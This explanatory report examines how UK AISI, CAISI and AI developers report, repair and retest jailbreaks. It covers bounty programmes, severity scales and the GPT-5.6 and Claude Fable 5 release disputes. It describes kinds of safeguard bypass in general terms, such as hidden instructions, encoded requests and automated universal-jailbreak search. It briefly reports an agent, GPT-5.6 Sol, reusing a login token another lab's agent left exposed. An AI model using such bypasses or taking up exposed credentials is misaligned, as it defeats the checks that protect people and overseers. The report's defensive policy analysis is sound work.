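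The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a fuller case for the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to restrict a fixed level of capability indefinitely, because a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. She would use the buffer to help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to prepare vaccines and protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

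A safeguard can therefore be useful even if it only makes a difference for a limited time. In the invented example, the strong safeguards reduce expected harm by £833 million a year compared with an unprotected system. If they hold for six months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, they reduce expected harm by about £417 million. If defenders also use those six months to halve the damage a successful attack would do, that benefit continues after the open-weight model appears.

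Clymer and colleagues leave such preparations out of their safety case, but the uplift model can account for them by lowering the damage figure or the chance of success. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue for reducing the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread, because controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

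The buffer for hacking is short and shrinking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that this gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A software company can fix a known fault in that time, but a hospital network or a water utility will struggle to replace its old equipment. Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together.

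A badly protected closed system can end the buffer even earlier, because the delay lasts only until attackers can easily use any system with the capability in question. A company that invests heavily in safeguards can therefore lose most of the benefit if a competitor doesn't. The easy jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test suggest that little buffer may remain for some kinds of request.

Expert forecasts support combining AI safeguards with DNA screening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers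 to screen their customers and orders. These figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the safeguards and how much from the screening. The 0.4% estimate also assumed that frontier models had to keep their weights closed, which the developers of today's leading open-weight models don't have to do.

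## Reporting faults to developers, repair and retesting

When UK AISI or CAISI finds a way past a system's safeguards, it tells the developer privately. Neither institute can order a repair, so the developer decides what to do. A quick repair matters because a universal jailbreak keeps working for everyone who has it until the developer fixes the fault.

### From a private report to a retest

Testers keep their reports private at first so that nobody else can use the attack before the developer has dealt with it. The developer needs enough detail to repeat the attack, including the exact inputs, the version of the system, the safeguards that were on and the number of tries.

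Repeating an attack can be difficult. A language model's output is partly random, so the same input may work once and then fail several times. If an attack works one time in ten, a developer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time. The testers may also have used a special configuration that behaves differently from the public product.

Once the developer has reproduced the attack, it can patch that attack or change the design that allowed it. For a patch, the developer might train a classifier on the reported attack and some close variations, which is quick and unlikely to affect many legitimate users. A design change takes longer and may introduce new faults, but it can stop a whole family of attacks. The developer can also patch the attack immediately and work on the design afterwards.

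The retest has to allow for chance too. If an attack worked one time in ten before the repair, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. Testers should also withhold some variations of the attack from the developer, as they hold back some requests when developing a jailbreak. If the repaired system blocks only the variations that the developer saw, it has mostly learned to recognise those examples. Testers should also repeat the harmless requests to check whether the repair has increased over-blocking.

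### OpenAI's repairs from May to August 2025

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards went through this cycle repeatedly. The two sides did not tie it to a single launch, and at their roughly weekly meetings, technical staff worked together on particular faults. The institute's reports led to three kinds of repair, according to OpenAI:

- engineering changes to the product
- corrections to the way its systems enforced its usage policies
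- extra training for the classifiers, aimed at particular weaknesses

Some of the faults lay in the product's configuration and were close to ordinary software bugs. OpenAI changed the configuration to address them. A better classifier would probably not have helped.

UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, some by hand and some with automated search. OpenAI tested the monitors against this set while improving them, but the institute's next round of new attacks was a harder test.

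OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the full moderation system to have become substantially stronger over the summer. UK AISI's own short post confirms that the work involved finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but it doesn't assess the result. Neither organisation published success rates from before and after the repairs. OpenAI was also learning from other testers, with more than 5,000 hours of work across three testing campaigns, so the improvement can't all be due to UK AISI's reports.

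### Anthropic's patches and its redesign

UK AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic gave five examples of their findings, and its responses varied.

| Broad kind of fault | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that misled early classifiers | Patched the faults |
| A universal jailbreak that disguised the whole harmful exchange | Restructured the safeguards |
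| Harmful requests in encoded form | Improved detection so that it would not depend on the type of encoding |
| Disguises tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system developed from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The second case shows why a developer might choose a repair that takes more work. If a classifier can't recognise a certain type of disguise, a patch may train it on one example, but the attacker can switch to another. Anthropic decided that the fault belonged to a class of vulnerabilities and restructured its safeguards to address that class. Its post does not describe the new structure or give retest results, so outsiders can't judge how many of those vulnerabilities the change fixed.

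Anthropic says the institutes also pressed it on its plans for after release, including what evidence it needed for its threat models, how it monitored the system in use and how quickly it could respond to a new attack. Such planning can help a developer prepare for jailbreaks it expects to miss.

### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary software bug

A programmer can often trace a conventional bug to specific lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from training data, so there may be no faulty lines to find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that faults in machine learning systems in general are often harder to identify precisely than software bugs, but can be easy to exploit.

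It can be unclear whether two jailbreaks are the same fault. If someone rewords a reported attack and it works again, the developer may regard it as a variation of the old fault, while the person who found it may want credit for a new one. Any count of a company's open or repaired jailbreaks depends on how the company settles such cases.

A patch may not fully fix a fault, because a classifier trained to block one wording of a request may still miss the same request in another wording. If the developer trains it to block a much wider range of wordings, it will also block more legitimate work. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those on earlier models, so they can block harmless prompts that they can't clearly identify as safe.

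There is also no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, whereas software companies can rate a bug from 0 to 10 on the public Common Vulnerability Scoring System. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyber attacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that Anthropic did not fix the fault immediately and described it as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US government considered it serious enough to restrict access to the model.

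Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that a shared standard would help developers decide which new findings to deal with first and explain the risk to governments. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and used four measures, which Quartz (2026) listed as the capability gained, its breadth, how easily it could be turned into a weapon and how easily the jailbreak could be discovered.

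The rating depends on what attackers can already do, as it does in the Frontier Model Forum's draft. SecurityBrief New Zealand described the draft's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used server software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before it became public would have helped attackers greatly, but one that finds it today gives them no advantage because ordinary scanners can find it too. Companies have not yet agreed on a standard.

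Finally, one jailbreak may work on several companies' systems, so the first developer to receive a report can repair its own product while its competitors remain exposed. Conventional software has the same problem when products share a faulty component, but companies can usually find out which products contain it. With a jailbreak, someone has to try the attack on each system. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest for attacks on agents, the organisers took attacks that had succeeded and tried them on models that had not been in the contest.

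*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would pass reports to organisations according to the subjects they subscribe to. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cyber security. UK AISI and CAISI test several companies' systems, so they are well placed to notice when an attack works on more than one. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of the 2025 work says whether the institutes pass such findings to other developers, and the institutes' promises of confidentiality could make that difficult.

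### What UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre proposed

On 2 September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how much AI developers could borrow from the way software companies handle vulnerability reports. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they started from the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and added UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging the Gray Swan contest.

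They considered two kinds of programme. A safeguard bypass disclosure programme gives outsiders a way to report jailbreaks, and a safeguard bypass bounty programme also pays them. Both could help a developer keep its safeguards effective after release. They also hoped the programmes would encourage responsible disclosure, bring in more of the security community and give researchers a place to practise.

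Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* gives three of their principles:

- The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review the system internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it opens the programme.
- It should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

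Without the second principle, a company may spend the first month paying outsiders to report faults that its own staff could have found in a day, which also leaves its reviewers less time for difficult cases. The third principle matters more for jailbreaks than for most software bugs, because a conversation that worked once may not work again. An identifier lets the developer recover the exact exchange and the version of the model that produced it.

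The authors also warned that having a programme does not in itself make a system secure, and that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. They wanted developers to have mature security management first because, as Rowe reports, companies without it might not handle the bypasses properly. If a company invites hundreds of reports but can repair only a few of the faults, the main effect is that more people know about the faults.

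The post supported borrowing from software security but did not assume that the usual practice would carry over. One open question was how to judge the severity of a bypass when the people rating it do not know where the model is in use. The same jailbreak might be harmless in a homework assistant and serious in an agent with access to a company's network. Another was how developers should mitigate weaknesses once they find them. Software developers can often simply correct the code and distribute the new version.

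Other questions concerned attacks that transfer between models and programmes, the incentives participants need, and how public a programme should be. Software researchers often publish the details of a bug after the company has had time to repair it. But if a repair blocks only some versions of a jailbreak, publishing the details could help people find the others.

### How bypass bounties run

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement if accepted, and submits findings for the company to grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that participants can't see the grading rules and need the company's consent to publish anything. Both have direct experience of reporting jailbreaks,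 and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so they know the process well but also have a stake in it.

OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks. It accepts reports of agent hijacking if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). That rule keeps OpenAI from investigating one-off failures, but it would also exclude an attack that works one time in five. An attacker who tried such an attack five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

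OpenAI's public bounty also requires a report to identify specific steps that would fix the problem, and OpenAI won't pay for suggestions of general improvement, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. This helps explain why jailbreaks fit badly into a public bounty, since the person who finds one can seldom tell the company how to fix it. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns for jailbreaks, on subjects such as biological risk.

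Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

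Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. Google has argued that such programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's redesign partly supports Google's point, but the company learned from an outside report that the redesign was needed.

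A researcher without a proper channel for reporting a fault may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that a company knew of a fault could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an understaffed inbox would explain the lack of response equally well.

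Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the confidentiality agreements. A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret while it prepares a repair, but the agreements can continue indefinitely, and they leave unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose system has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company at once. A coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has done this for conventional software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports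 about AI into that centre's process.

Government testing and bounties find different kinds of faults. Anthropic values bounties for the number and variety of reports, and specialist teams for finding complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. A government team with inside access can keep retesting a fault through several repairs, whereas a bounty participant usually has little reason to continue once paid.

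### Whether repairs last

By the time GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI had reported. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected further testing to find similar ones. These statements can both be true if OpenAI blocked the reported jailbreaks but similar ones still worked.

OpenAI made a firmer claim about the work of four private testing organisations, which began on 3 June and continued for more than a month. It reported that it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. This claim covers only the faults that the testers reported, and a company can truthfully repeat it after each round of testing even if testers keep finding new faults.

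The time UK AISI needed in each round would be better evidence of whether the repairs made the system harder to break. If UK AISI had needed two hours in the first round, ten in the second and 40 in the third, the repairs would have been working, even though it succeeded in every round. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the time for each round.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 12 jailbreaks, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, which suggests that its ten are about half of the total, so there are about 20 altogether. If only one jailbreak appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 120, and repairing the 21 that the teams had found would leave most of them open. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It tends to underestimate the number of faults because both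 teams find the easy ones. The teams must also agree on when two jailbreaks are the same.

FAR.AI's prepared attacks failed on Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that repairs against known methods have held up. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, UK AISI's adaptive search still got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. The redesign after the institutes' earlier discovery may have blocked one class of attack, but it did not make the classifier resistant to a program that keeps searching for others.

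OpenAI and Anthropic now prepare for the possibility that repairs won't last. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them hard to find. It runs automated attacks continuously after release and keeps a rapid response team. Anthropic has a similar aim, and it requires customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This is a drawback for customers with confidential work, and Anthropic acknowledged a cost to its own business.

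A repair also has to keep working in the next model. Developers can check this with regression tests, which repeat old attacks and harmful requests on each new version. Some repairs do not carry over automatically. For example, the classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6's internal activity depend on patterns that differ between models, so OpenAI has to train them separately for each model.

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol measured ordinary refusals by the model alone, without classifiers. On the most severe requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3%, which OpenAI called a slight regression. On harmless requests, the share answered without an unnecessary refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI had trained the model on cases near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Many users would accept slightly fewer safe answers in return for fewer unnecessary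 refusals, particularly as the classifiers provide further protection, but a company that retested only the harmless requests would have missed the decline in safe answers.

UK AISI can repeat its own earlier attacks before a release only if the developer gives it access to the new version, and that access became less certain in 2026. Even with access, it may be unable to check a repair, as happened with the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

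## Reporting to policymakers and the public, and the effect on releases

UK AISI and CAISI report a fault to the developer first. Ministers, security agencies and the public may hear about it later, through accounts written by the institutes or the developer. These accounts leave out different things, so an official and a customer can form different views of how well the same system is protected.

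### Who writes the account of a test

The institutes' private briefings probably contain the most detail. UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies to identify emerging threats, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express. Its staff decide how to word these briefings, and outsiders can't tell whether a minister who is told that a jailbreak took six hours is also told how much inside access the testers had.

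Developers brief officials too. Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An official may therefore hear the company's view of its safeguards before reading any tester's report.

In a system card, the developer controls both the wording and the timing. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it gave a small group of partners early access to the model. The safeguards section describes the company's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used 700,000 GPU-hours, but none of UK AISI's attacks. The institute took hours to find universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI reported in July in the card for the public launch. Some of the institute's testing may have taken place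 between the two cards, and OpenAI may have told its early customers about the jailbreaks privately.

A developer may also be the only public source for a government's verdict. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards on its Fable 5 model and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no attack times or success rates from CAISI's tests, so readers can't tell what the researchers meant by "extraordinarily strong".

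The institutes have more control over their own posts. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It can also add its own caveats. According to Digital Watch, the institute stressed alongside its GPT-5.5 results that its capability tests did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, and that its simulated networks had no active defenders.

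What readers learn about an incident can depend on who reports it. After UK AISI's security incident in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a login token that "another lab's agent" had left exposed. That was accurate, but only the institute's report identified the other agent as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

UK AISI's Trends Report combines two years of results and does not name the systems in its safeguard comparisons. The government's press summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours "between model generations", a roughly 40-fold improvement. The evidence for that figure covers only two systems and one subject, biology, but a minister who read only the summary could easily conclude that the whole industry had improved by that much.

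The institutes also exchange findings with one another. The British and American institutes have published joint assessments, most recently of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but they disclose little of what they share privately. Their confidentiality agreements with developers may limit what they can pass on. These exchanges will matter more to Britain if American officials keep UK AISI from testing new models before release, as Politico's sources said they did in September 2026. CAISI's findings might then be the only government results British ministers have on launch day.

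### Whether to name the systems that failed

UK AISI names AI models in some publications but not in others. It left names out of the comparisons in the Trends Report, and the New York Times agreed for safety reasons not to name the chatbot in the anthrax session. But the institute named GPT-5.5 when it published the six-hour jailbreak, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra in the title of a post about unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

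Buyers have the most obvious interest in seeing the models named. Raconteur advised companies in finance, healthcare and other regulated industries to stop relying on trusted suppliers for AI security and to run their own stress tests and red-teaming. It based this advice partly on results for 22 models, which it described as anonymised. A bank that follows the advice has to pay for tests to find out what the government may already know. Naming the models would also put pressure on the companies with the weakest safeguards and let researchers see whether a developer had improved over time.

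The main argument against naming a tested product is that attackers would learn which one to try first. This is most serious when the developer has not yet fixed the fault. A company could also respond to bad publicity by withholding its next model, which neither institute could force it to provide. Naming may also be unfair, because a result may describe safeguards that the company has since replaced, and a company that refuses all testing gets no bad results.

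Some evidence counts against the fear that institutes will lose access if they publicly name the models they test. The British and American institutes named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and UK AISI named GPT-5.5 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both let UK AISI test later models. However, OpenAI had already included the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in its own system card, so the GPT-5.5 case shows little about how a company would react if it wanted a result kept quiet.

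The institute could address most of the safety objection to naming models by waiting until the developer has had time to fix the weaknesses, then publishing the model's name and version and the date of the test. Waiting helps less with open-weight models, but naming them is also less harmful because users can remove their safeguards anyway.

### How much detail helps attackers

Almost no one proposes publishing the exact wording of a working jailbreak, because anyone could then use it. It is harder to decide whether to publish the kind of weakness found, the tasks the testers tried and the design of the safeguards.

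OpenAI's June card summarizes an internal report on its safeguards, leaving out details that could help an attacker. The company also developed four scenarios for novel biological threats but did not publish them, because a description could give someone ideas. It showed them to selected outside experts, which helped it write six proxy tasks for testing its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used while attempting these tasks.

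Readers can't tell whether 93.5% is a good result, because they don't know how hard the tasks were or how many prompts the test included. Secrecy still seems justified, because the scenarios are themselves dangerous and a review by a few trusted specialists is much better than none.

Testers also have good reasons to publish more than a headline figure. Other developers need to know the broad kind of weakness so they can check their own systems for it, and researchers can't challenge a result without knowing how the testers got it. Officials need enough detail to judge whether a jailbreak is serious.

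Much of the information now missing from public accounts, such as the testers' access to GPT-5.5 and the hours they spent on each round of GPT-5.6, would give an attacker very little help. Davies has been willing to give attack times in a public talk without naming the model. For each test, an institute could safely publish:

- the version of the system and the date
- the harm domain and the number of requests
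- the access that the testers had
- the hours of human work and the amount of automated search
- whether anyone had tested the repair

These facts might show an attacker which subjects a company guards poorly, so the institute might still have to wait for a fix before publishing them. They would not explain how to carry out the attack.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

Neither institute can block a release, but other parts of government can pressure a company. In June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, requested that OpenAI at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

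OpenAI agreed. It began the preview on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

GPT-5.6's capabilities, rather than a failed safeguard test, seem to have prompted the request. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards on models that powerful. Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model. None of these reasons involves a jailbreak found by UK AISI or CAISI. Officials had already decided that the model's capabilities called for caution, and they were asking for time to test it.

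CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article does not specify whether CAISI tested the safeguards, the model's capabilities or both. On 7 July a source said that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI planned the public launch for two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told employees that he hoped for a wider release after a couple of weeks, so CAISI's tests probably added little delay beyond what the company already expected.

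The White House disputed that it had approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory federal licensing of AI models. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026).

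The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI had less freedom than this suggests. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, and no competitor would have wanted the same treatment. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users.

UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 seem to have affected the safeguards more than the launch date. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported and then released the model.

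This was consistent with OpenAI's own rules, which require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company decides. OpenAI expects every model to have some universal jailbreaks, so a new one need not stop a release unless it changes the company's view of how easily people could use the model to cause severe harm.

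### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had much less choice when it withdrew Fable 5. It had released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards made for a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

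Researchers at Amazon, not a government institute, found the jailbreak that led to the order. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Both governments had helped test Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the total red-teaming by all parties at thousands of hours and reports that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

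Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. When the company repeated the tasks from Amazon's report, older models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It also said that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to the whole industry could in effect stop new releases by leading developers, according to LB.ua's *Компанія Anthropic заявила що уряд США зобовязав її закрити доступ іноземцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

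Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself, but its account fits the outside reporting. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* called the decision odd because existing models could already do what Amazon had described. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so officials may have had other evidence.

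Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's known role was to review the safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A government safeguard test therefore helped return Fable 5 to the market, but no published account suggests that such a test contributed to its removal.

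The new classifier targets only the reported technique, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | UK AISI |
| What it unlocked | Several software vulnerabilities and one example of exploit code | Help with a wide range of prohibited cyber requests, including long agent tasks |
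| Stage | After release | Before the public launch |
| US government's action | Binding export controls, because of the jailbreak | A request for a limited preview, because of the model's capability |
| CAISI's known role | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model during the preview |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

The narrower jailbreak led to the harsher response, perhaps for good reason. Amazon's technique worked on a product already on sale, while UK AISI had inside access and reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI before the public launch. But neither company could have predicted its treatment from a published rule, and Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

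Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

### Can these tests support a verdict?

Some critics argue that nobody should use the institutes' tests to declare a model, or the industry, safe or unsafe. Raconteur reported that the critics point to the lack of a standard method, since institutes in different countries use different assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic, which submitted models for testing, made a similar complaint about the differences between the British and American institutes. Participation is also voluntary, so a company can decline to submit the system it is most worried about, and the models tested may not represent the whole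 market.

The British government replies that the tests are not meant to give a verdict. It described the Trends Report as a record of what AI systems can do in controlled tests, not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk, and stressed that the report makes no policy recommendations.

That is a fair description of the report, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. The same announcement included the claim that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, which many readers would take as a verdict. And if the institute doesn't judge whether a model is safe enough to release, the developer decides, usually with the same test results and a commercial interest in going ahead.

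The lack of a standard method is a bigger problem for good results than for bad ones. When UK AISI gets a model to answer every prohibited request in a set, it has shown that the safeguards can fail, whatever method another institute would have used. But a company that advertises a clean result from one institute may have had an easier test than its competitor.

### Laws and promises about testing

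The American system relies on developers' cooperation. Trump's June order gave several agencies 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough for the government to want early access. The government would then ask for up to 30 days with each model before its release, according to CIO Dive. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access, and the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). GPT-5.6 arrived before the 60 days were up, so OpenAI and the government had to improvise.

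Another law firm, King & Spalding, describes this early access as meant for capability testing. A company could therefore cooperate fully, and the government might still learn little about how hard the company's safeguards are to bypass. The White House has also denied that it conducts oversight of AI models, calling such oversight an overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

Anthropic went further on safeguards when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners early access to the safeguards as well as the model. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes independently. These would be useful changes, but they are one company's commitments, made at the end of a dispute with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models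 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology firms agreed to internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but the accord is voluntary. An auditor can also check whether a company followed its own procedures without trying to break its safeguards. How much the public learns about jailbreaks from the audits due in Illinois from 2028 will depend on whether auditors have to attack the system or only inspect the company's records.

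The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

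The Act does not set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. If the Commission's own experts broke a model's safeguards in six hours, the Commission could order the developer to act, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot do. But it would still have to decide whether six hours was too short.
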